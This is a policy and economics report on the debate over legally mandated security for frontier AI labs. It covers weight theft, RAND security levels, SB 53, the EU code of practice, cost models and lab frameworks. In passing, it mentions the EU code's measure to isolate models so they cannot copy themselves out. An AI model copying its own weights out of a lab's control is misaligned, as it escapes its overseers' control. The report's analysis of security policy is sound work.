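# Free-market and accelerationist arguments against mandatory security for AI labs

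## What a security mandate would require, and who opposes one

A security mandate would legally require the companies that build the most advanced AI models to protect those models, the research behind them and the systems they run on against theft and tampering, with a penalty for failure. Some governments and researchers want such a mandate for frontier labs, the companies working at or near the highest current level of capability, mainly to prevent theft by foreign states. Venture investors, free-market think tanks and a loose movement of technologists who call themselves accelerationists oppose a mandate, or oppose AI regulation in terms broad enough to cover one. A 2025 California statute and the European Union's AI Act already address the issue, but neither sets a level of protection that every lab must reach.

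### Model weights and research ideas

Most of the debate concerns model weights. Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains that weights are the natural target because they contain the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens with a trained model (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. He also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which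 the numbers fit, but that is a much smaller secret and he may be able to infer it from the weights.

Saving money is only one reason for a foreign state to steal a model. A developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers, but not when a copy is running on somebody else's machines. A state could use a stolen copy to break into computer networks, for example, without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer couldn't take the copy back. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a language model of Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Nobody has shown that a state was behind either leak, but many of the national security experts RAND interviewed believed that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks never become public.

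*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. RAND judged these ideas far harder to contain than model weights, partly because they are spread across documents, messages, experimental systems and employees' memories. Someone can also take an idea through a brief conversation, a few lines of code or a glance at a screen. RAND put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice and to block. At one megabyte per second, transferring a single terabyte takes more than eleven days.

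Stolen weights give a thief one model, which becomes outdated as better models appear, while a stolen training method can improve every model he builds, once he has the chips and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central defence, meaning that few people hold a complete insight and each knows only what the job requires. At the upper levels of protection, this implies isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. A mandate confined to weights can therefore leave most of a lab's working habits alone, at least at moderate levels of protection, whereas one that covered research ideas would regulate how scientists talk to one another.

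### RAND's five security levels

People discussing how much protection is enough usually use RAND's 2024 scale, which runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5). RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, from guessed passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

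| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; access logs; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept on servers only, never on laptops; mandatory outside security reviews; rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying; several people must approve sensitive actions; two independent layers of security |
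| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; processing inside chips that shield the weights even while in use; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

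The requirements become much more demanding at higher levels. SL2 is mostly good corporate practice applied without gaps. SL4 requires what RAND called significantly more compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels before it, and may change how a company lays out its data centres. SL5 was out of reach when RAND wrote. RAND judged that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies. The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, attempts to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres.

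The experts also agreed less about the higher security levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but when it came to SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed about whether a lab must cut the number of people with access to its weights to the low tens, and whether limits on the rate of outgoing data can work without crippling legitimate use. A law requiring SL4 or SL5 would therefore mandate security where specialists disagree about what works. RAND described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and left open which models need which level.

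### Forms a mandate can take

"Mandatory security" covers several legal instruments that differ a great deal in what they would do to a lab.

The most demanding mandate in daily practice is a statutory duty with audits. A legislature orders companies to meet a security standard, and officials or outside assessors check that they do. In American health care, for example, federal rules under the health privacy law HIPAA require hospitals and insurers to safeguard electronic patient records, and the health department can audit and fine them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches an equivalent for AI developers, with inspections, government-run attempts to break in, and power to suspend operations. The closest existing law for AI is the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity but relies more on developers' own documentation than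 on inspectors.

A duty to publish is much lighter. It requires a company to tell the public how it protects its model weights, but lets the company choose the protections. California's SB 53 imposes this kind of duty and also requires the company to do what it published.

Government can also set security terms as a customer. The US programme FedRAMP requires cloud computing providers to pass a security assessment before they sell to federal agencies. Mitch and colleagues proposed extending the programme to AI developers. A lab that dislikes the terms can decline the business, so the pressure depends on how much the business is worth to it.

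Under a licensing requirement, a company may not operate until it has approval. The operator of a US nuclear power plant, for example, needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and one of the conditions is a cybersecurity plan. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to obtain a licence before training a model. Opponents still argue against licensing more than against anything else on this list, but those arguments may have little force against a duty to publish.

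### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that included a direct cybersecurity duty. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the act's chaptering that day as the last step in its passage. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

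Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The act does not define "unreleased". The natural reading is that it covers models that customers use online while the weights stay on the developer's servers, but not open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

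The act sets no minimum level of security. It requires a company to deliver whatever security it promises, whether that is SL4 or modest precautions, and to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. A company that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. For a company at the revenue threshold, each penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity if they explain the redaction and keep the full version for five years. An earlier version of the bill included annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the legislature dropped them before passage.

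Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, contrasted the act with New York's RAISE Act as it then stood, which required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections rather than only to describe their practices and follow them. SB 53 also gives way to federal law wherever Congress pre-empts it.

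### The EU's code of practice

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to maintain adequate cybersecurity, among other duties. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet that requirement. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed the code as an adequate means of showing compliance, and for companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026 and can include demands for access to a model or for its recall.

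Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers security. A signatory sets a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it intends to withstand, including non-state outsiders, insiders, and any others it expects. The first two are roughly the attackers covered by RAND's SL3. The goal has to cover hostile states only if the developer expects them to attack, given what its models can do, so the code does not require every signatory to meet SL4 or SL5.

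It is nonetheless far more specific than SB 53. Signatories keep a register of every device that holds a copy of unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, run background checks on people who could access them, and isolate models so they cannot copy themselves out. They also commission regular outside security reviews where their own expertise falls short. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. It explains its choices in a report to the EU's AI Office, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's study. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

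Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This limits the burden of its security requirements to developers whose models match or exceed the best open-weight models, and the threshold rises whenever someone releases a stronger one.

SB 53's security clause covers only model weights, and almost all of the code's detailed measures concern weights and the systems that hold them. Neither sets up anything like the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think research ideas would need.

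### The opponents

None of the three groups that resist regulation has focused on lab security, though some come closer to the topic than others.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, is the leading voice among investors. It campaigned against SB 1047 and speaks for what it calls "Little Tech", meaning startups rather than large established technology firms. It also invests in AI companies that regulation would affect. The firm generally holds that government should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. That position would rule out many security mandates, but the firm developed it to oppose liability and safety-testing rules. Andreessen has addressed lab security more directly. In 2024, while arguing for open models, he wrote on X that he assumed China was already taking the research and code of American labs.

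The think tanks include the Cato Institute, a libertarian organisation in Washington; the R Street Institute, which favours free markets and limited government; the Abundance Institute, a Utah group that promotes new technologies; and the International Center for Law and Economics, which studies the costs of regulation and competition policy. They write mostly about AI rules in general: licensing, liability, and the prospect of fifty different state laws. R Street's work is the most relevant here because it also runs a cybersecurity programme. The others usually leave readers to infer how their arguments about AI regulation apply to a duty to guard weights, and the inference does not always hold. For instance, an objection to officials approving products before release has little bearing on a rule about encryption keys.

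Accelerationism, or "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), took shape online in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos" and started a computing hardware company. Accelerationists want AI progress to go faster and control over it to stay dispersed. They have written least about protecting labs from theft. Their fear of concentrated power applies readily to security rules that would bring intelligence agencies into the labs, but they mostly haven't worked out that argument themselves. The groups also overlap, since Andreessen has publicly identified himself with e/acc.

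Put together, the objections to a security mandate come down to five claims:

1. A mandate is needless, because labs already have strong reasons to protect weights that cost them so much to make.
2. The cost of compliance weighs more on small firms than on large ones, so a mandate would entrench the companies that already lead.
3. Strict security slows research by restricting who may see, share and work on what.
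4. Secrecy fails in the end against capable states, and open publication is safer than relying on it.
5. Security powers would give the government a hold over what labs build, release and say.

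## The claim that labs will protect valuable weights without being told to

Opponents who consider a mandate needless argue that labs already have a strong motive to prevent theft, because they earn back the cost of training by selling access to models whose weights they keep private. Business customers who trust a lab with confidential data may also leave after a breach. Labs have the money and skilled engineers to protect their weights, and they know their own systems better than any inspector could. The measures that keep out competitors also hinder foreign spies, so they protect the public too. On this view, a legal duty would either require what labs already do or make them spend more on security than it is worth.

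Mitch and colleagues set out much of this claim at the start of their RAND report, then answer it. They grant that market and reputational incentives may push labs to guard their intellectual property, that several leading labs have published security commitments, and that many have the resources to act without government help. But they doubt that these incentives are enough to protect against highly capable states. They argue that a lab racing to build better models may treat security as a burden that slows it down, and may invest less if it believes its rivals are investing little. They don't estimate how large the shortfall would be. They advise policymakers to choose between a mandate and lighter measures based mainly on how dangerous they think frontier AI is and how much they trust market incentives.

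Free-market writers express the same confidence in private firms when they discuss AI in general. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, associate this view with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who favours "permissionless innovation" and would limit government to enforcing existing law and helping industry regulate itself. The economic argument about security specifically comes from an earlier dispute over computer networks.

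### Free-market economics of cybersecurity

In early 2012 the US Congress was considering more than a dozen cybersecurity bills, several of which would have let federal regulators dictate how companies secure their networks. Dourado and Brito (2012) opposed such regulation in *Is There a Market Failure in Cybersecurity?*, a short paper for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. They compared network security with door locks. Americans are not legally required to fit a particular lock, because householders bear the loss if they are burgled. Most people buy a standard deadbolt, and someone with valuable paintings may add an alarm or a guard. Dourado and Brito argued that companies likewise have good reason to protect their networks and know them better than outsiders do.

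Supporters of regulation answered that much of the harm from a cyberattack is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the firm that decides how much to spend on security. An attack on a bank's network, for instance, also hurts thousands of customers, so the bank may spend too little. Dourado and Brito accepted that such harms exist but denied that they automatically justify a rule. *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (Dourado 2012), a longer paper, explained how markets sometimes deal with externalities on their own.

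People can bargain over who should prevent a harm. Dourado gives the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. If the damage exceeds the cost of a fence, one of them will build it or pay the other to, whoever is legally liable. This works only when rights are clear and a deal costs little to make. Where deals are costly, a business may find another way to profit from a benefit it provides to others. Harbour owners in 17th-century Britain could not easily charge passing ships for the light of a lighthouse, but they built lighthouses because these brought in ships that paid harbour fees. Informal pressure can also help. Security staff at internet service providers knew their counterparts at other providers and acted on one another's complaints about infected machines, partly because they would need the same favour later.

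Dourado's argument most relevant to AI labs concerns inframarginal externalities. Suppose that society gains when everyone can read, that children learn to read by the sixth grade, and that nobody leaves school before the ninth. A subsidy for schooling would add lessons without raising literacy, because families already buy the part of education that benefits everyone else. Similarly, a company that could lose enormous sums in an attack may buy so much protection for its own sake that there is little harm to others left to prevent.

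The evidence that companies behave this way is indirect. *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good?* (Powell, 2005) uses the financial industry as a test case. According to Dourado, it draws on a 2004 survey in which executives valued security highly and 63 per cent of firms had raised their security budgets over the previous year. Dourado and Brito add a finding by the research firm Forrester that security's share of IT budgets at North American and European companies rose from 8.2 per cent in 2007 to 14 per cent in 2010. These figures don't establish whether companies spend enough, a point Dourado says Powell makes too. Dourado also cites an estimate from 2000 that companies overinvest, since security brought them a lower return than their other technology spending. But a return that counts only the company's gains leaves out any benefit to others.

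Labs could, in principle, spend too much on security. Kobayashi (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs*, notes that people acting separately can buy too much of some kinds of security, such as locks and safes, partly because a stronger lock may send the burglar to a neighbor's house. Similarly, a lab could spend money to become a harder target than its rivals, but the public would gain little if the thief then stole a comparable model from one of them.

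Neither Mercatus paper claims that markets always work. Dourado and Brito accept the case for intervention when a chemical plant emits a colourless, odourless gas that can cause cancer. A secret theft of weights is similar in that the people it endangers don't know about it, so they can't bargain with the lab, sue it or complain.

### How much security a firm will buy

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a simple model of how much a firm should spend on protecting information. The model shows when the self-interest claim holds and when it fails.

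Let v be the probability of a theft if the firm spends nothing, L the loss a theft would cause, z the amount the firm spends on security, and a the effectiveness of that spending. In one common version of the model, spending z reduces the probability of theft to v/(1 + az), so each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm chooses z to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

vL/(1 + az) + z

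It should stop spending when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens at z = (√(avL) − 1)/a if avL is greater than 1. Otherwise it should spend nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab faces a 50 per cent chance of theft if it does nothing (v = 0.5), that a is 0.1 per $1 million spent, and that a theft would cost the lab $2 billion. The lab does best by spending $90 million, which leaves a 5 per cent risk. Now suppose the theft would cost everyone, including the lab, a total of $50 billion. The best spending for that total loss is $490 million, which leaves a 1 per cent risk.

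| Losses counted | Size of loss | Best spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own | $2 billion | $90 million | 5% |
| Everyone's, if outsiders lose little | $2.2 billion | $95 million | 4.8% |
| Everyone's, if outsiders lose a great deal | $50 billion | $490 million | 1% |

A lab that spends $90 million has cut its risk by nine tenths. In a survey it would look like a company that takes security seriously, so survey evidence can't settle whether voluntary spending is enough. The lab's next $1 million would save it $1 million in expected losses and save outsiders $24 million. If the lab voluntarily raised its spending to $490 million, it would be $320 million worse off on average, but the combined spending and expected losses of the lab and outsiders would fall from $2.59 billion to $990 million.

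Dourado's argument about inframarginal externalities fails in this example. In the literacy case, the public stopped gaining from extra spending before families stopped paying. Here every reduction in the chance of theft helps outsiders in the same proportion as it helps the lab, so outsiders would still gain a lot from further spending when the lab stops. The argument holds if outsiders have little to lose. With an outside loss of $200 million, the best level of spending for society is only about $5 million more than the lab would choose by itself, too little to justify inspectors and penalties.

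In this version of the model, the gap depends on the ratio of the total loss to the lab's own loss. The lab accepts a risk equal to the level that is best for society times the square root of that ratio. In the example, the total loss is 25 times the lab's, so the lab accepts five times the best level of risk. Supporters and opponents of a mandate are therefore arguing largely about that ratio, even when they appear to be arguing about markets and government.

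### What theft costs the lab and everyone else

Supporters of a mandate think outsiders could lose a great deal if a hostile state ran a stolen model. Past experience is little help in estimating that loss. Mitch and colleagues point out that, unlike nuclear power or electricity, AI has little record of private security failures causing serious harm to society. They also note that not every lab has accepted that advanced AI could threaten society, citing a 2023 remark by Meta's chief AI scientist, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous".

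Winter and Bullock argue that the case for leaving AI to the market usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubt about how capable it will become. Hardly anyone, even among strong supporters of markets, thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. Winter and Bullock expect truly transformative AI to have military uses that might be as significant. Someone who predicts enormous advances in AI therefore can't easily assume that a stolen model would harm only its owner, though this doesn't prove that current models are that dangerous.

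The lab's side of the ratio, its own loss from a theft, is also uncertain and may be smaller than the strongest version of the self-interest claim suggests. Someone who copies the weights leaves the lab with the original, so the lab doesn't have to pay for training again. It can lose future profit, but how much depends on who the thief is. The lab could lose much of its revenue if a competitor sells the stolen model cheaply or a criminal publishes it, but it may lose no customers if an intelligence agency uses the model quietly.

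An openly available rival model need not ruin a leading lab. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects the claim that open-weight models will end investment in frontier AI, arguing that it is inconsistent with the view that the frontier remains steep and valuable. The argument concerns models that developers give away, but if it is right, a lab whose weights were stolen and published could also still earn money by staying ahead. The lab would then lose less from theft than its training bill suggests, which would weaken the free-market claim that labs have enough at stake to protect themselves.

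Reputation is a weaker incentive too when the stolen property is a model. Dourado's main example is the 2011 breach of Sony's PlayStation Network, after which Sony faced lawsuits and offered every user $1 million of identity theft insurance. Sony's customers knew about the breach and had reason to be angry because the stolen data was about them. A lab's customers lose nothing directly when a spy copies its weights, and they may never hear of it. Dourado's section on "Espionage and Consumer Privacy" covers the security of customers' data but doesn't discuss theft by foreign states. The self-interest claim is therefore more convincing for commercial thieves than for the foreign intelligence services that a mandate is mainly meant to stop.

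However, a state may pass stolen weights to its own companies, which could then compete with the lab. The lab would lose sales just as if a competitor had stolen the weights, so it would have more reason to guard against state hackers.

### Large minimum costs and ageing models

The formula assumes that the first dollar of security helps most and that every further dollar helps a little. This may be roughly right for passwords, access controls and staff training, but wrong for protection against a determined state, which can look for whichever weakness remains. Closing nine routes to the weights may achieve little if a tenth stays open. Some measures on RAND's SL5 list, such as a completely isolated network, are also hard to buy in small amounts.

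Suppose, again for illustration, that spending beyond $90 million does nothing until the total reaches $1 billion, when the risk falls from 5 to 1 per cent. The lab would have to pay another $910 million to reduce its own expected losses by $80 million, so it won't. Counting everyone's losses, the same step would save $2 billion, so it would be well worth taking. The lab would therefore stop at about a tenth of the spending society needs, whereas in the smooth version of the model it stops only slightly short.

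Dourado allows for this in a footnote, writing that when people can only choose between distinct steps, even an inframarginal externality will sometimes lead to a market failure. But a large minimum cost also makes a badly chosen mandate more wasteful. Under these assumptions, a law that forced the lab to spend $490 million would buy no extra protection, and if the threshold were $3 billion, crossing it would cost society as a whole more than it saved. A legislature that wants to stop states from stealing weights has to know roughly where the threshold lies, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about which measures would stop them.

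The second complication is that a lab has less reason to protect a model as its earnings decline, which can happen quickly once a better model appears. If the lab's loss from theft in the example fell from $2 billion to $500 million, the best amount for the lab to spend on security would drop from $90 million to $40 million, and the risk of theft would double to 10 per cent. If the old model could still do outsiders as much harm as before, the best amount for society would hardly change.

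Whether the harm outlasts the commercial value depends on why the value fell. If somebody has released an equally capable open-weight model, a thief gains little by stealing the old one, and the EU's code of practice drops its security requirements in roughly that situation. If the lab has replaced the model with a better one that it also keeps secret, the old weights could still be among the most powerful a foreign state or criminal group could get. A lab that no longer sells a model can protect it cheaply by deleting it or storing it offline. The difficult case is a model that brings in modest revenue, runs on many servers and is still ahead of anything freely available.

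### The race argument

In January 2025 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why Security Comes First* that labs bear most of the cost of investing in security, while the harm from investing too little falls on a much larger group, perhaps the whole world. A lab with lax security may not discover a theft, and if it does, the public may never find out and penalise it. Competition may widen the gap between labs' incentives and the public interest, because a lab that pushes much harder on security than its rivals may slow its research and products and lose ground in the market.

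Competition between labs adds to the externality argument. Suppose two labs of equal ability each choose between ordinary and strict security, and strict security delays new models by three months. If both choose strict security, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, it falls three months behind. Each lab may therefore choose ordinary security whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone be strict. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Brundage wants labs to improve security "in a coordinated way", so that no lab is put at a disadvantage by moving first.

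The Gordon-Loeb model can include this pressure. Suppose that every dollar the lab spends on security also costs it a dollar in business lost to faster rivals. Its optimal spending then falls from $90 million to about $61 million, and the remaining risk rises from 5 to 7 per cent. The lost business is a cost to the lab but not to society, because another company gains it. A rule that bound every American lab would remove that cost among them. But security would still delay their research, and the rule would not bind labs in China, so a domestic mandate can end a race between American companies while leaving them slower against foreign ones.

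The argument depends on strict security slowing research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post written for people who work on AI safety, agrees that security strong enough to stop states would slow research "a lot", including safety research. If labs could adopt most of the useful measures with little delay, they would lose little by adopting them first, and only the ordinary externality problem would remain.

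Competition can also give a lab more reason to guard its secrets. If a few months' lead is worth billions, theft by a rival does more damage than it would in a less competitive industry. Racing therefore gives labs reasons both to skimp on security and to invest in it, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is larger. A lab protecting its lead has a reason to keep out other labs, but less reason to worry about a spy agency that doesn't sell anything.

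Dourado, writing about networks, further argues that companies that deal with one another repeatedly can escape a prisoner's dilemma by cooperating for as long as the others do and retaliating when they don't. There are few frontier labs and they compete again with every generation of models, which should help. But each lab would need to know whether the others were cooperating. An internet provider can see harmful traffic arriving from another network, whereas a lab can't see how well a rival guards its servers. Labs could agree to share audit results or accept inspections by an industry body. Mitch and colleagues sketch such a body and expect it to set weaker standards than government would, because companies could decline to join.

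Brundage calls for strong pressure from governments, civil society or the public, but does not specify a statutory mandate. His argument supports coordination, and a legal duty is only one way to achieve it.

### Liability, insurance and contracts

A free-market economist can accept that outsiders stand to lose a great deal and still reject a mandate. If the problem is that labs don't pay for harm to others, the law could make them pay and let them decide how to prevent it. This works perfectly in the model, where a lab liable for the full $50 billion will choose to spend $490 million without a regulator telling it how, and will look for cheaper ways to get the same protection.

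Liability works less well when victims can't trace the harm. Suppose a court could connect only one theft in ten to the damage it caused. The lab would then expect to pay for $4.8 billion of outside losses instead of $48 billion, and would spend about $174 million on security. That would leave a risk of 2.7 per cent, clearly better than 5 per cent but still well above 1 per cent. A state that steals weights will try to hide the theft, and even if the theft becomes known, victims of a later cyberattack may be unable to prove that the stolen model was involved. A company also can't pay more than it has, so bankruptcy limits how much the threat of a catastrophic judgment can influence it.

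Free-market writers disagree about liability. Dourado opposed making internet providers liable for damage from infected machines because he thought lawsuits would destroy the providers' informal cooperation.

Insurance can strengthen a firm's incentive to improve security, since an insurer may charge more when security is poor or require particular measures. But it covers what the customer stands to lose, and a lab that isn't liable for harm to outsiders has no need to insure against it. Without liability, then, insurance is likely to do little to prevent that harm.

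Contracts are the closest thing to a private mandate. Any business that handles card payments must follow the payment card industry's data security standard. Dourado cites the standard as evidence that markets can supply security rules without the state. Mitch and colleagues include it among the compliance regimes they study, and say the founders of these regimes believed that market forces alone were insufficient. Both descriptions are reasonable, because individual shops had too little incentive to protect card data, and an industry body made security a condition of doing business with it.

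AI has no obvious counterpart to the card industry. A lab's commercial customers can demand protection for their own data, but they have little reason to pay to protect the rest of the world from a stolen model. The potential victims are too numerous and too hard to identify in advance to negotiate with the lab. Government is the one large customer that cares about the wider harm, so its position is somewhat like that of the harbour owner who builds a lighthouse. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary security standards and would make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Defense Department already does with its contractors.

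### What regulators know and want

The remaining free-market reply is that government may do worse than the market it is trying to correct. Dourado asked what a regulator would order companies to do, and found few specific examples of worthwhile precautions that firms were neglecting. He concluded that if firms did underinvest, it was probably more from ignorance than from poor incentives. Regulation wouldn't fix that if the regulator knew no more than the firms.

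RAND's lists of measures answer part of this challenge by naming specific precautions for frontier labs, but they don't provide the evidence Dourado asked for, that every measure is worth its cost. Writers who are open to regulation have raised similar concerns about cybersecurity in general. In *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025) say that "substantial homework" remains before governments regulate to correct perceived failures. They contrast this gap with the legal and economic study that normally precedes a decision to block a merger.

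Critics also doubt government's competence. In the mid-2010s the Mercatus Center described the federal government's own cybersecurity weaknesses as deep, systemic and the result of decades of poor practice. But Winter and Bullock argue that some government institutions know far more than almost any company about resisting espionage by states, because they have run a system of classified information and security clearances for decades and have intelligence about what foreign governments want. Both points can be true, since the agencies that understand foreign spies aren't necessarily the ones that would write and enforce a rule for labs. An agency with experience of hospital records or cloud software might impose a checklist that does little against a foreign intelligence service.

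Regulators and their advisers have interests too. Dourado and Brito warn that people can make a lot of money by exaggerating cyber risks. They compare this to a law setting minimum standards for front gardens, which would lead professional gardeners to lobby for higher standards. Security firms that sell audits could likewise lobby for stricter rules for AI. This is a good reason to distrust risk estimates from people who profit from them, but it applies equally to labs that would save money if the risk were small.

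How much a regulator's ignorance matters depends on the stakes. In the smooth version of the example, suppose a law makes a lab spend $490 million on security. If outsiders have only $200 million to lose, the law wastes about $310 million. If they have $48 billion to lose, it saves about $1.6 billion. On those figures, the mandate breaks even if there is about a one-in-six chance that the larger loss is the true one. The result holds up fairly well even if the rules are clumsy. If half of the extra $400 million went on measures that achieved nothing, the mandate would still save nearly $1.3 billion in the high-loss case. But the result doesn't hold if effective security has a large minimum cost and the law requires less than that, because the lab would spend the money and get no protection. The calculation also counts only security spending and losses from theft, leaving out any slowdown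 in research and any harm from giving government more power over labs.

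## How labs have secured themselves so far

The leading labs have all promised to protect their model weights, and some have added substantial protections that no law required. Their promises are firmest against criminals and commercial spies and weakest against foreign states. A company protecting only its own profits would stop at roughly that point, but the labs could also have stopped there because security against states is very hard to build.

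### What the labs promise

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insider threats to protect unreleased model weights. They did not commit to a specific level of security and faced no penalty for falling short. Two months later Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

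The developers' frameworks differ in how much they promise about theft:

| Developer | Date of framework | Main promise about theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Keep protections aimed at criminals, political hackers and corporate spies; recommend SL4 to the whole industry for more dangerous models |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Aim for SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, as a recommendation for the whole industry |
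| OpenAI | April 2025 | Have security controls in place before deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field |
| Meta | February 2025 | Guard the most dangerous models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Prevent theft by motivated attackers who don't work for a state |

Several of these promises depend on cost or on what rivals do. Meta's wording allows commercial considerations to limit protection. Google DeepMind argued that one developer's precautions are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. OpenAI added in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies in the kind of race Brundage describes would write promises much like these.

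### Anthropic and SL4

Anthropic has published the most about its security and has both strengthened and weakened its commitments. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company expected upcoming models to come closer to the ASL-3 threshold, so it started the work before any of its models required it. The security measures include two-person approval for access to the model weights and a cap on the rate of outgoing data.

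In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security was meant to stop. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled insiders whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to the company's record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The standard therefore no longer covered an ordinary employee being blackmailed by a foreign government.

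A larger change followed on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic had previously said it would put protection at about SL4 in place before its models reached a higher level of danger. It now only recommends SL4 to the industry as a whole, though it still commits to ASL-3 whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments without lowering any existing protection. The SL4 commitment was never unconditional, because the older policy let Anthropic do less if competitors did less. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower standard and will go higher if others do or if it has a clear lead.

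Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of top AI research teams. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following its industry recommendations alone, because if one developer paused to build stronger protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. This is close to the race argument. Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, but concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether those conditions hold. Labs face the same difficulty in any informal bargain over security they can't observe.

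This supports the view that competition holds security back, since Anthropic has gone further than most companies in publishing safety commitments but declines to promise SL4 on its own. A free-market economist could answer that Anthropic was describing a situation that it says "has not yet arisen", and that a company can drop a promise and still keep working on security.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a long list of further security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic recommends SL4 for a model that capable, so by its own dates such a model could arrive months before the improvements are due. It also doesn't specify in the goal which RAND security level the improvements would reach.

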